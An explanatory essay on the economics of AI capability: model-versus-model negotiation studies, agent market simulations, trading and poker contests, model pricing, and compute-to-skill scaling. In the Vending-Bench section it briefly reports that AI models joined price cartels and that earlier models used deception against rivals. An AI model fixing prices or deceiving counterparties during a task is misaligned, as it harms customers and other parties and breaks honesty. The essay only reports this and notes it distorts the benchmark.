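In *Project Deal*, Opus's sellers earned more than Haiku's, but a comparison of two models can't show whether returns rise or fall as models improve. Suppose Anthropic had added a third model halfway between Haiku and Opus. If its sellers had earned $0.50 more than Haiku's, the second half of the upgrade would have been worth $2.18, and returns would be rising. If they had earned $2 more, the second half would have been worth $0.68, and returns would be falling.

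### Losses from a mismatch

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine older models negotiate the prices of real products, from electronics to cars and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, the buyer's agent had a budget, and they could bargain for up to 30 rounds. To measure what a weaker agent costs its user, the researchers used 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they compared. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the better bargainers, negotiating with a copy of itself.

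| Weaker model, facing DeepSeek-R1 | Extra paid as buyer | Revenue lost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.09% | 14.13% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.09% | 7.62% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.10% | 6.94% |

Weaker sellers received 9.5% less on average, and weaker buyers paid about 2% more. The average price in these deals was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect a small number of houses.

The table understates the seller's loss because it measures revenue, not profit. If the goods cost 80% of the baseline price, a seller who accepts 14% less loses about 70% of the profit. Thin margins probably explain why GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 across all the negotiations. A modest gap in bargaining skill became a large gap in profit, as it did for the bolt makers competing on price. Some of the losses were plain mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases,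 compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

The choice of model mattered more for sellers than for buyers. Switching between the best and worst buyers changed the average discount by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while switching sellers changed it by 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of newer models including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also found that every model did better as a seller. But the buyer's and seller's advantages in *Project Deal* were nearly equal, so the pattern may depend on how the market works.

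Zhu and colleagues also pitted six sizes of one model family against each other, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Larger models got better deals in both roles. This is good evidence that deals improve with size across many levels, but the shape of the curve would depend on whether size is counted in parameters or in doublings.

### Creating value and dividing it

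When a buyer and seller haggle over price, the seller's gain is the buyer's loss. Many business deals also contain terms that can make both sides better off, such as the size of an order. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, separated gains made at the other side's expense from shared gains in 9,840 negotiations between language models.

In their game, a shop that expects to sell either about 40 or about 80 units bargains with a supplier over how many to order and what to pay in total. Only the shop knows which of the two to expect. The order size determines how much profit the two can make together, and the payment determines how they split it. The researchers tested three models each from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, one from each capability tier. In the main experiment, every model bargained with a copy of itself.

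| Tier | Share of the maximum joint value | Deals that lost money for one side | Rounds of bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 |

Joint value rose by 5.4 points from the first tier to the second and by 2.5 points from the second to the third. Joint value had to level off because it can't exceed 100% of the maximum. Results also varied widely within the lowest tier, where Google's baseline model reached 98.7%, Alibaba's 89.8% and OpenAI's 84.6%. Only Google's could reason at length before answering, so that ability may largely explain the jump between tiers.

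The flagships bargained for extra rounds, and in the experiment each round reduced the value of the deal by a set proportion. With that reduction included, the three tiers captured 65.4%, 68.0% and 65.3%, so the flagships lost their advantage and did no better than the weakest models. In practice, a round between two programs takes seconds, so the figures without the reduction are probably closer to what a company would see.

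Joint value levels off when a task is nearly solved, but harder deals leave more room for improvement. In *From Chats to Markets*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave models 160 tasks such as renting a flat, in which the two sides care to different degrees about the price, the length of the lease and other terms. To create value, the agents have to find out what the other side wants most. With the same model on both sides, average joint value ranged from 57% of the maximum for the weakest of five models to 67% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

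Where the gains do taper off, a cheaper model may be enough. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Agentic Inequality* that such a "good-enough tier" could serve most basic uses of agents. That reasoning applies to creating value, but a user with a good-enough agent can still get a smaller share of that value if the other side has a better one.

Liang and Xu tested this by pairing GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint value.

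| | GPT-5-mini buys | GPT-5.2 buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini sells | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 sells | 35.2% | 37.9% |

The stronger model got better deals as both seller and buyer. It made $931 on average selling to GPT-5-mini, which made $680 on average selling to it. It did better partly by holding out longer before agreeing. Patient bargaining was also associated with better results in *TERMS-Bench*, where the quickest agents tended to settle for less.

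The table can't show whether an agent's share follows a curve as the skill gap changes. Averaged over both roles, GPT-5.2 took 58.6% against GPT-5-mini, which took the other 41.4%, and any agent facing its own copy takes 50%. Those three points always lie on a straight line because the two agents' shares add up to 100%. To find a curve, an experiment needs gaps of at least two different sizes.

In Liang and Xu's matches between flagship models, Gemini-3-Pro averaged 5.7 points above an even split against GPT-5.2 across both roles, and GPT-5.2 averaged 3.7 above against Qwen3-Max. Gemini-3-Pro averaged 8.9 above against Qwen3-Max, close to the sum of the other two leads, so the gains from better bargaining look linear over gaps this small. The models rank differently at creating value. Qwen3-Max created slightly more joint value when paired with a copy of itself than GPT-5.2 did, but GPT-5.2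 took the larger share when the two played each other.

Liang and Xu calculate that capability explains 66% of the variation in joint value that their design accounts for, but only 8% of the variation in the buyer's share. The 8% figure is a poor measure of what a stronger agent gains, because it comes from negotiations in which both sides used the same model. When the two sides used different models, switching which model was the seller moved the buyer's share by about 17 points. Changing the level of patience in each agent's instructions moved the share by about 40 points.

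Some *Project Deal* participants asked for an aggressive negotiator, but this had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for those participants' higher asking prices.

### Do small advantages snowball?

A small edge that stays small in a single negotiation could grow in a market with reputations, because winning one job helps an agent win the next. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a freelance market to test this. In each round an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The platform favours bidders with good reputations and low prices, and each completed job updates the agent's reputation.

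Eight language models and two simple fixed strategies competed over 100 rounds in each of 10 runs of the market. An equal split would have given each agent 10%. OpenAI's freely downloadable GPT-OSS-120B came first with an average of 15.0%, and its GPT-5 came second with 14.2%. Five other models took between 9.6% and 13.0%. Llama 4 Maverick took 3.7%, less than either fixed strategy.

No model came close to dominating the market, but the rules prevented it. Each round offered 16 jobs and no agent could do more than three, or about 19%, so the leader was already fairly near the limit. Such a limit is artificial because an AI agent can run many copies of itself. In a separate simulation, Chiu and colleagues found that a single agent could take over the market when agents could take on many jobs at once and every job was of the same type.

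The agents in that simulation acted at random, so the leader did not gain its position through a better strategy. Reputation can evidently concentrate a market even when skill plays little part, as popularity did in the experimental music market. Chiu and colleagues found less inequality when there were more types of job, because agents could build reputations in different niches. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64 types.

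Another of their experiments comes closest to testing for a curve. The researchers varied only the instructions given to one model, GPT-5. One addition told it to assess its own skills, another to study its rivals, and a third to plan ahead. All eight combinations of these additions competed in the same market, which the researchers ran 10 times. The version with none of the additions took 7.5% of the market, and the version with all three took 18%.

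The six versions in between averaged about 12.4%, near the 12.75% midpoint of those two figures, so the result is close to a straight line. If each addition had been worth more than the last, the average would have been well below the midpoint. The result isn't conclusive, because the six versions mix one addition with two, which could hide an S-shape, and a limit on jobs per agent may have held back the best version. Additions to a prompt are also only a rough stand-in for units of cognition.

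### Trading against the whole market

Public contests between models attract more attention than these experiments, but most have too few runs to rank the competitors. In the first season of the best-known trading contest, Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1, six models started with $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks, ending in November 2025, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. The top two, Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek, finished with $12,231 and $10,489, and the bottom two, Grok and GPT-5, with $4,208 and $4,126, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Together the six lost about 30% of their money.

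ThinkAdvisor (2026), carrying a Bloomberg report, describes a later contest with more runs, in which eight models traded American technology stocks in four two-week competitions. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models together lost about a third of their capital. The report also cites a blogger's count of 11 such contests. At least one model made money in every contest, but the median model did so in only two.

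Neither contest produced a ranking clearly different from what chance could produce, and a winner in every contest is weak evidence of skill. If each model has the same 6 in 32 chance of making a profit, and the results are independent, a field of eight will include at least one profitable model about 81% of the time. The leader may also have taken the most risk, like the traders in volatile markets. Nof1's founder said that in the stock contest Qwen was comfortable with heavy borrowing, which increases both gains and losses.

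The models traded mainly against the rest of the market, including professional firms with better data and faster execution, so being the best of eight chatbots may have been worth nothing. Public results could also understate what AI can do. The investor Alexander Izydorczyk said no trading bot he followed had shown a lasting edge, but he expects anyone who finds one to keep it quiet.

### Rival vending machines

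Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which a single model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, managing suppliers, prices and stock. The score is the average of five runs. In the Arena version, several models compete directly by running machines in the same place, and they can email, trade with and pay one another.

In the solo test reported by TechFeed, Claude Opus 5 came first, turning $500 into an average of $11,182. In the Arena round of 24 July 2026, it came second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 made over a third less against rivals than alone, as we would expect from price competition. Second place finished about $3,800 ahead of third, while first finished only about $400 ahead of second. We can't tell from a single round whether similar gaps would recur, or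 even whether GPT-5.6 Sol would win again.

The final balance also depends on more than business skill. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 performed worse than earlier models both alone and in the Arena. It still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors did, and Andon Labs found no sign of the deception those models had used. If a model earns more partly because it is willing to fix prices, its final balance is a poor measure of its capability.

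### Poker over too few hands

Poker players compete for a fixed sum, so the game should suit this question well, but luck has a large effect on the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* describes a five-day tournament in which nine models each started with $100,000 and played no-limit hold'em with a $20 big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. *AI Poker Tournament Results*, by SweetSoftPillow, reports that after 3,799 hands each, OpenAI's o3 had won $36,691, Claude Sonnet 4.5 $33,641 and Grok $28,796. Meta's Llama 4 lost everything.

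The standard deviation of a player's results in this game is typically something like 100 big blinds per 100 hands, or about $12,000 over 3,799 hands. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain all of o3's profit, and Llama 4 was clearly worse than the rest. The order of the top three could easily be chance, since only $7,895 separated first from third. To show that o3 was really better than Claude by the margin it won by, the two would have to play about half a million hands. Newer contests are longer but still well short of that. *Poker Arena* ran seven models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands.

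Wide gaps show up much sooner. In *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), six models played each other one-on-one, in one 1,000-hand match per pair. GPT-5.2 won 143 big blinds per 100 hands over its five matches, far more than luck would plausibly produce. The ranking of the other five models is much less certain.

Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes a more careful way to rank AI models at chess. Google's public tournament was a knockout, but its official rankings use more than a hundred matches between every pair of models. Even a hundred games are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 70 Elo points or larger. At a 70-point gap, the better player is expected to score about 60%.

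In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, an average of about 12,000 hands per model. GPT-5.2 got the highest rating, 1131.8, but it was only marginally ahead of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, which cost far less per hand. A lead that small could be luck over that many hands, so the extra money bought little or no measurable advantage.

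## How the market for AI models rewards the leader

Companies that buy AI models can pay for the best one or get a nearly equal one for much less, as in the poker test. If Rosen's superstar theory describes this market, the developer with a slightly better model should make most of the sales, and its income should depend on how much better its model is than the runner-up's.

### One model, many copies, too few chips

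A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer can copy onto as many computers as it has. Training costs the same no matter how many people use the model. A recorded song is similar in both ways, but playing it again costs almost nothing, while every answer from a model takes time on expensive chips. So developers usually charge other companies by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word.

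In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Within days the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips to serve them (Taboga 2026, *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*).

Rosen's single seller earned $10 million from a ten-cent lead on each of 100 million units. A developer with the same lead and the same demand, but chips for only 30 million tasks, earns $3 million, and the runner-up serves the other 70 million. Because the leader can't serve those customers, the runner-up can raise its price, which lets the leader charge more too. A shortage of chips makes a lead in quality less valuable but lets several developers earn a margin.

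Developers are spending heavily to escape that limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Part of the revenue from a leading model therefore goes to chipmakers, just as part of the trading firms' winnings goes to the exchanges.

### Buyers spread across many models

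The most detailed data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines OpenRouter's records with data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. During 2025 the largest developer on OpenRouter held between 25% and 50% of the tokens, and the second held 15% to 30%. The leader kept changing. Anthropic reached 50% early in the year, Google passed 40% by midyear, and Elon Musk's xAI took share from both in late August with a cheap, fast coding model.

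Most buyers did not use the best model. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests of reasoning, science and coding into an Intelligence Index. In December 2025 the top model scored above 70, but half of all tokens went to models scoring about 44 or less, and 90% to models scoring about 60 or less. The average score was 51 for models used in programming and 32 for models used in translation.

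Sales were much more concentrated within single uses than in the market as a whole, because different models led in different uses. Economists often measure concentration with an index that is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. The index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. For translation it was close to 8,000, about the same as if one firm had 89% of the market and another had 11%.

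Translation also shows that a dominant share can be worth little. Translation users paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens, while users working on search engine optimisation paid $1.40. The leader in translation made nearly all the sales but probably earned little on each, like Rosen's single seller with a close rival.

Taboga estimates that closed models (those whose weights are kept private) from the four leading American developers fell from 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 to 23% by July 2026. Their use still grew almost fortyfold, because total traffic grew about 110-fold. Their share of spending is also larger than their share of tokens. Taboga cites a study of mid-2025 that put the average price per million tokens at $1.86 for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. At those prices, 23% of the tokens would bring in about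 70% of the money. This figure is rough, because prices have changed and the other 77% includes some closed models. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly young technology companies, and its data leave out subscriptions to apps such as ChatGPT.

### What a better score costs

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with their Intelligence Index scores. Each extra point was associated with a price about 3.9% higher. If a model scoring 40 costs $1, a model scoring 50 would cost $1.48, one scoring 60 would cost $2.18 and one scoring 70 would cost $3.22, so the same gain in score adds more dollars to the price at higher scores. They warn that a point near the top of the index may not represent the same improvement as a point near the bottom. The score alone also explained only about 10% of the variation in log prices.

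Whether a model was open mattered far more to its price. Open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score. Any company with enough chips can download an open model and sell access to it. More than 20 companies sell access to some of these models, and this competition should keep prices fairly near the cost of running them. If closed models cost about as much to run, most of their price is margin that helps pay for training. The gap could also reflect higher running costs or qualities that the index doesn't measure, such as reliability and legal guarantees.

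Among the highest-ranked AI models, prices don't follow scores closely. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the Artificial Analysis ranking for 1 September 2026, in which closed models took the first four places and open models the next four. The best open model scored three points below the leader and cost 60% as much. It scored two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and cost 30% as much. The leader therefore scored a point higher than Fable 5 at about half the price.

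Token prices exaggerate some of these differences, because some models use more tokens to reach an answer. Taboga lists what Artificial Analysis paid to run its whole set of tests on each model in July 2026.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Cost of the whole test | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
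| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |

Kimi K3 cost 70% less per token than Fable 5 but only 57% less for the whole test. It was also the slowest model on the list.

Competition between near-equals should push prices down towards cost, as it did for the bolt makers. That is roughly what happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and science tests, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for it, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Kimi K3 came about as close to the frontier but was priced like the frontier models. One likely reason is the shortage of chips, since a seller that can't meet its current demand gains nothing by undercutting its rivals.

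### How fast buyers switch

New models win customers quickly. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of all use, up from about 30% in September. None of them existed in February. *Demand for LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by Fradkin, found that demand for an improved model settles within a few weeks.

Much of this switching is between models from the same developer. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was barely affected. In such cases the developer earns less from an improvement than the new model's sales suggest, because many of those customers were already paying for its old model.

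Firms also tend to use mainly one model at a time. In any month, more than half of the firms on Azure used only one, and most of the others sent over 90% of their work to a single model. Taboga attributes this partly to the difficulty of switching, since firms have set up permissions, connections to other software and tests for a particular model. Large savings can still lead a firm to switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

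Even when two sellers offer the same open model, the cheaper one doesn't take every customer. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a seller who charges 10% less gets about 11% more use. Part of that response comes from OpenRouter's software, which favours cheaper sellers when customers leave the choice to it. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, compared different models and found that a 10% lower price went with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That comparison understates how much buyers care about price, because the more expensive models are often better.

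### How long a lead lasts

The price of a given level of AI performance falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report research by Epoch AI on the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell about 13-fold a year, though the decline slowed from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition and better technology remove it.

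At the initial rate, the price of a given level of performance falls by two thirds in the first three months. Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens to run and sells for $25. Three months later, buyers can get the same performance for about $8.50, less than the model costs to run, so the developer must cut its costs or sell something better. Closed developers mostly sell something better. They changed a model's price in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for sellers of open models, and usually introduced its successor at a similar price.

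Customers who keep moving to the newest model therefore see much smaller savings. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that the price of a given model fell by only about 10% a year, while prices adjusted for quality fell by about half. The cost of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. The quality-adjusted estimate is fragile, since leaving out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed it by two thirds.

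Several researchers have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates an average lag of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows the lag on the Artificial Analysis index shrinking from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months.

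These estimates may all be too low. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If open models do better on familiar tests than on new work, customers will notice a lead for longer than public rankings suggest.

The value of a larger lead depends on how rivals catch up. Suppose each point of lead brings in $10 million a month and rivals close two points a month, about the rate that Epoch AI's lag implies. A four-point lead lasts two months and earns $40 million. An eight-point lead earns $160 million over four months, so doubling the lead quadruples its earnings, because the lead is larger and also lasts longer. But if rivals copy the whole advance after four months whatever its size, the two leads earn $160 million and $320 million, so doubling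 the lead only doubles its earnings.

One case points towards the second pattern. OpenAI's o1 raised the top score by about as much as GPT-4 had, but its lead was shorter. GPT-4 stayed on top for roughly a year, while R1 matched o1 about four months after o1's preview in September 2024. A single comparison can't establish a rule.

### Does only the leader earn a margin?

On one reading, a developer's reward rises more and more steeply as its model improves. Anything that rivals can match sells for little more than cost, so nearly all the profit goes to whoever offers something nobody else does. The newsletter Interconnects argues that this could last because the best closed models keep making new, more valuable tasks possible while open models catch up on the old ones.

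On the opposite reading, imitators erase the leader's margin almost as soon as it appears. Epoch AI noted in its review of 2025 that the best open models able to run on a home computer were a year or less behind the frontier, so it is hard for a developer to keep an advantage without improving its models. But leading developers also push prices down themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna brought the cost of one science test down 725-fold in under 18 months. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues from such cases that open models threaten the leading developers less than they appear to.

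The data fit each reading only in part. Most tokens go to models well below the top, and closed models sell for several times the price of open ones with the same score, so the leader is probably not the only developer earning a margin. But a developer that stopped improving would lose its margin within months. The economic model in *How should AI be priced?*, a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts an outcome between the two readings. Buyers with the most valuable work stay with the premium model, those with the least valuable work use the cheap open one, and the premium developer cuts its prices for those in the middle.

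Share prices after Kimi K3's release offer a rough test. Shares in Zhipu AI, whose GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open model, fell 35% in two days, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Futures linked to OpenAI and Anthropic fell only 5% and 2%, and shares in Alibaba, which also develops models, fell less than 1%. Other news moved markets that week, including a wider fall in chip shares, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the release. Taboga's explanation is that Alibaba and the large American companies also have assets that a rival model doesn't replace, such as customer relationships, cloud services and finished products. Zhipu AI was losing first place among open models and had less else to sell.

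The reward for being ahead looks steep and short-lived. The evidence that it is sharply convex is weaker, because index points have no fixed size and developers' sales don't show what they keep after paying for chips and training the next model.

### When the model competes for the work itself

An AI system can also compete for jobs directly, for example by bidding for translation contracts. Unlike a person, who can fill one post, a model can fill as many as its operator has chips for. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. The same chips could run far fewer copies of the most expensive model, so the best model should go to the jobs where its lead is worth most, much as the best manager goes to the largest firm.

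Copying also lets competitors share the same ability. Suppose a new model saves a contractor $100 on each job compared with the next best model. If only one contractor has it, that contractor can keep almost $100 a job. If every contractor can hire it, they undercut each other until customers get the saving, minus any extra the developer charges for the model. The developer can charge up to $100 extra per job while it has no close rival. Once another model does the job as well, almost all of the saving goes to customers. With the skill gap between contractors gone, only a gap between developers still earns money.

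Contractors who hire the same model can still differ in their data, their tools and the number of copies they run. Suppose two firms enter a design contest with the same model, and each submits the best of several independent attempts. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of all, so a firm that makes *n* attempts against a rival's *m* wins with probability

*n* / (*n* + *m*)

This is Tullock's ratio form with *r* equal to 1, so each extra attempt adds less to the chance of winning than the last. In practice the gains may shrink faster than this formula implies, because copies of one model often produce similar answers. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which adding near-identical agents soon stopped helping much, while mixing different models, tools and instructions worked better.

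The firms would together spend half the prize, as in any such contest between two equals. If the contract were worth $1 million, the developer of the model they both used would collect $500,000 whichever firm won.

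## Whether more cognition earns rising or falling returns

In a design contest between copies of one model, each extra attempt adds less to a firm's chance of winning than the one before. Writers on AI disagree about whether the same is true when a competitor spends more computing power on thinking better. Some discuss how computing power turns into skill and others how skill turns into reward, so they are often answering different questions.

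### Hard problems and small advantages

Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer, argues in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* that each increase in intelligence achieves less than the last, because the work needed to solve hard problems grows much faster than the size of the problems. His example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than in the 1950s, yet exact calculations are still impractical for anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work when the system doubles in size.

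Naam supposes that designing a mind follows the same rule, so a mind twice as intelligent takes four times the work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one only 19% more intelligent, and the next gain would be about 9%. All these gains together would amount to one doubling of the first AI's intelligence.

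The ceiling depends heavily on how fast the work grows with intelligence. If the work grew as intelligence to the power 1.25 instead of 2, the total gain would be a factor of 16. With a power of 1.1, it would be a factor of about 1,000. Naam is right that any power above 1 leads to a ceiling, as long as every AI in the series uses the same hardware, but the ceiling could be far above the starting point.

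Gwern Branwen, replying to Naam in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, makes a similar point about ceilings and adds that an AI could use more hardware. Branwen spends much of the reply arguing that even if an AI can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, the reward can be large in competitive settings, and small advantages accumulate. One example is a shipping company that cuts the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes, in an industry where profit is only a few percent of revenue.

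Suppose such a company has revenue of $100 million and costs of $97 million. Cutting costs by 1% raises its profit from $3 million to almost $4 million, or by about a third. A second 1% cut adds about the same amount again, so the reward is steep but close to linear. Branwen's example shows that a small advantage can bring a large reward, but it doesn't show that each improvement earns more than the last.

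More recent sceptics mainly question how much extra cognition adds to skill. The economist Noah Smith collected several of their arguments in his newsletter Noahpinion in July 2026. The AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to "making the ball rounder", since polishing a nearly round ball changes little. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that in many fields trained people are already close to the limit that chance sets. They predict AI will not meaningfully beat such people at forecasting elections. Clifford Sosin argues that a better reasoner fills the gaps between known facts faster but doesn't produce new facts.

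A common argument in online debates is based on evolution. Humans owe their dominance to intelligence, so natural selection should have kept increasing it until the drawbacks outweighed further gains. The usual reply is that the drawbacks were biological. A human brain uses 15% to 20% of the body's energy and has to fit through the birth canal, and neither limit applies to a data centre.

Smith accepts that the sceptics may be right about individual minds. He mainly replies that people can build more data centres and run more copies, which increases the amount of thinking without improving its quality. That leaves open what happens to a competitor who uses compute to think better than a rival.

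### From compute to a chance of winning

Computer chess has also been used as evidence against an intelligence explosion. A post from Princeton CITP, a university centre that studies technology policy, plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. The ratings rose nearly linearly for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the quality of algorithms grew exponentially.

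Elo points measure the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. If a player's rating rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, the player's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow as a power of compute.

Suppose a competitor's skill, in logits, equals *k* times the natural logarithm of its compute *c*. Under the difference form, its chance of winning a single prize is then

*p* = *c*ᵏ / (*c*ᵏ + *R*)

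*R* is the total strength of all the rivals, which we hold fixed for now. *k* is larger both when compute turns into skill more easily and when luck matters less. The formula is Tullock's ratio form with compute in place of strength.

To find out whether returns rise, we need the gain from one more unit of compute, which is

*k* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *c*

If compute grows by 1%, dividing by *c* lowers this gain by 1%. Meanwhile *p* × (1 − *p*) changes by *k* × (1 − 2*p*) percent, because *p* itself has moved. The gain therefore rises only if *k* × (1 − 2*p*) is greater than 1, which means that

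*p* < (*k* − 1) / (2*k*)

This limit is the same as the one for strength under the ratio form. If *k* is 1 or less, returns to compute fall from the first unit. If *k* is 2, they rise until the chance of winning reaches 25%, and if *k* is 4, until it reaches 37.5%. The limit stays below 50% for any *k*.

The table shows one competitor facing a single rival who has one unit of compute. The figures in brackets are the percentage points that the last half unit added.

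| Competitor's compute | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33.3% (33.3) | 20.0% (20.0) | 5.9% (5.9) |
| 1 | 50.0% (16.7) | 50.0% (30.0) | 50.0% (44.1) |
| 1.5 | 60.0% (10.0) | 69.2% (19.2) | 83.5% (33.5) |
| 2 | 66.7% (6.7) | 80.0% (10.8) | 94.1% (10.6) |
| 2.5 | 71.4% (4.8) | 86.2% (6.2) | 97.5% (3.4) |

When *k* is 2, returns to compute stop rising once the competitor has 58% of the rival's compute. When *k* is 4, they stop rising at 88%. So against one rival, only a competitor who is behind can face rising returns.

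### How large is *k*?

The best-known measurement comes from Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 agents on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing against itself. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the agents during training and calculated their Elo ratings from 1,024 games per pairing.

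At every board size, the best rating for a given amount of training compute stayed flat at first, then rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, and flattened again once the agents played perfectly. While it was rising, ten times the compute added about 500 Elo points.

Jones summarises this as needing about twice an opponent's compute to beat it two thirds of the time. Those two-to-one odds would make *k* exactly 1, but the fitted slope implies a larger value. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so the 500 points gained from ten times the compute multiply them by 10 to the power 1.25, which makes *k* about 1.25. Twice the compute then wins about 70% of games.

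The rounding matters because returns to compute never rise when *k* is 1 but can rise when it is above 1. With *k* equal to 1.25, they rise until the chance of winning reaches 10%, which against one rival happens at about 17% of that rival's compute. In both cases, a Hex agent with close to as much compute as its opponent faces falling returns.

Jones also describes a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, that gives a player with twice its opponent's compute exactly two wins in three. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. This is the design contest with random numbers in place of designs. We would therefore expect a *k* of 1 if extra compute only gave a player more independent tries. A competitor gets rising returns against a fixed field only if extra compute does more than that.

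Agents can also use compute during the game to search more possible moves. On the 9 × 9 board, Jones found that an agent with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. Fifteen times the search is therefore worth roughly 500 Elo points, which gives search a *k* of about 1.06. If a developer increases training and search together, the two exponents add up to about 2.3, and returns rise until the chance of winning reaches 28%. That total assumes the trade-off holds over a wide range. It also counts compute in multiples of each budget, although a developer pays for training once and for search in every game.

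Other board games follow the same kind of law. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found that ratings rose with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago, with similar exponents in both games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that because the slope in Hex is the same for every board size, a developer can predict how much compute a given level of play will need. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, report the same relationship in the histories of chess and Go programs.

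These estimates all come from games with exact rules, and the AlphaZero agents practised nothing else. The negotiation and market experiments with language models compared models by size or price tier, so they don't give a value of *k* for business contests. *k* could be lower there, because negotiations and trades depend more on luck and on facts that thinking can't supply.

### Shrinking gains from training compute

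Language models have a well-measured link between compute and a different kind of performance. During training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it does so. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use the formula

loss = 1070 × *C* to the power −0.155, plus 1.7

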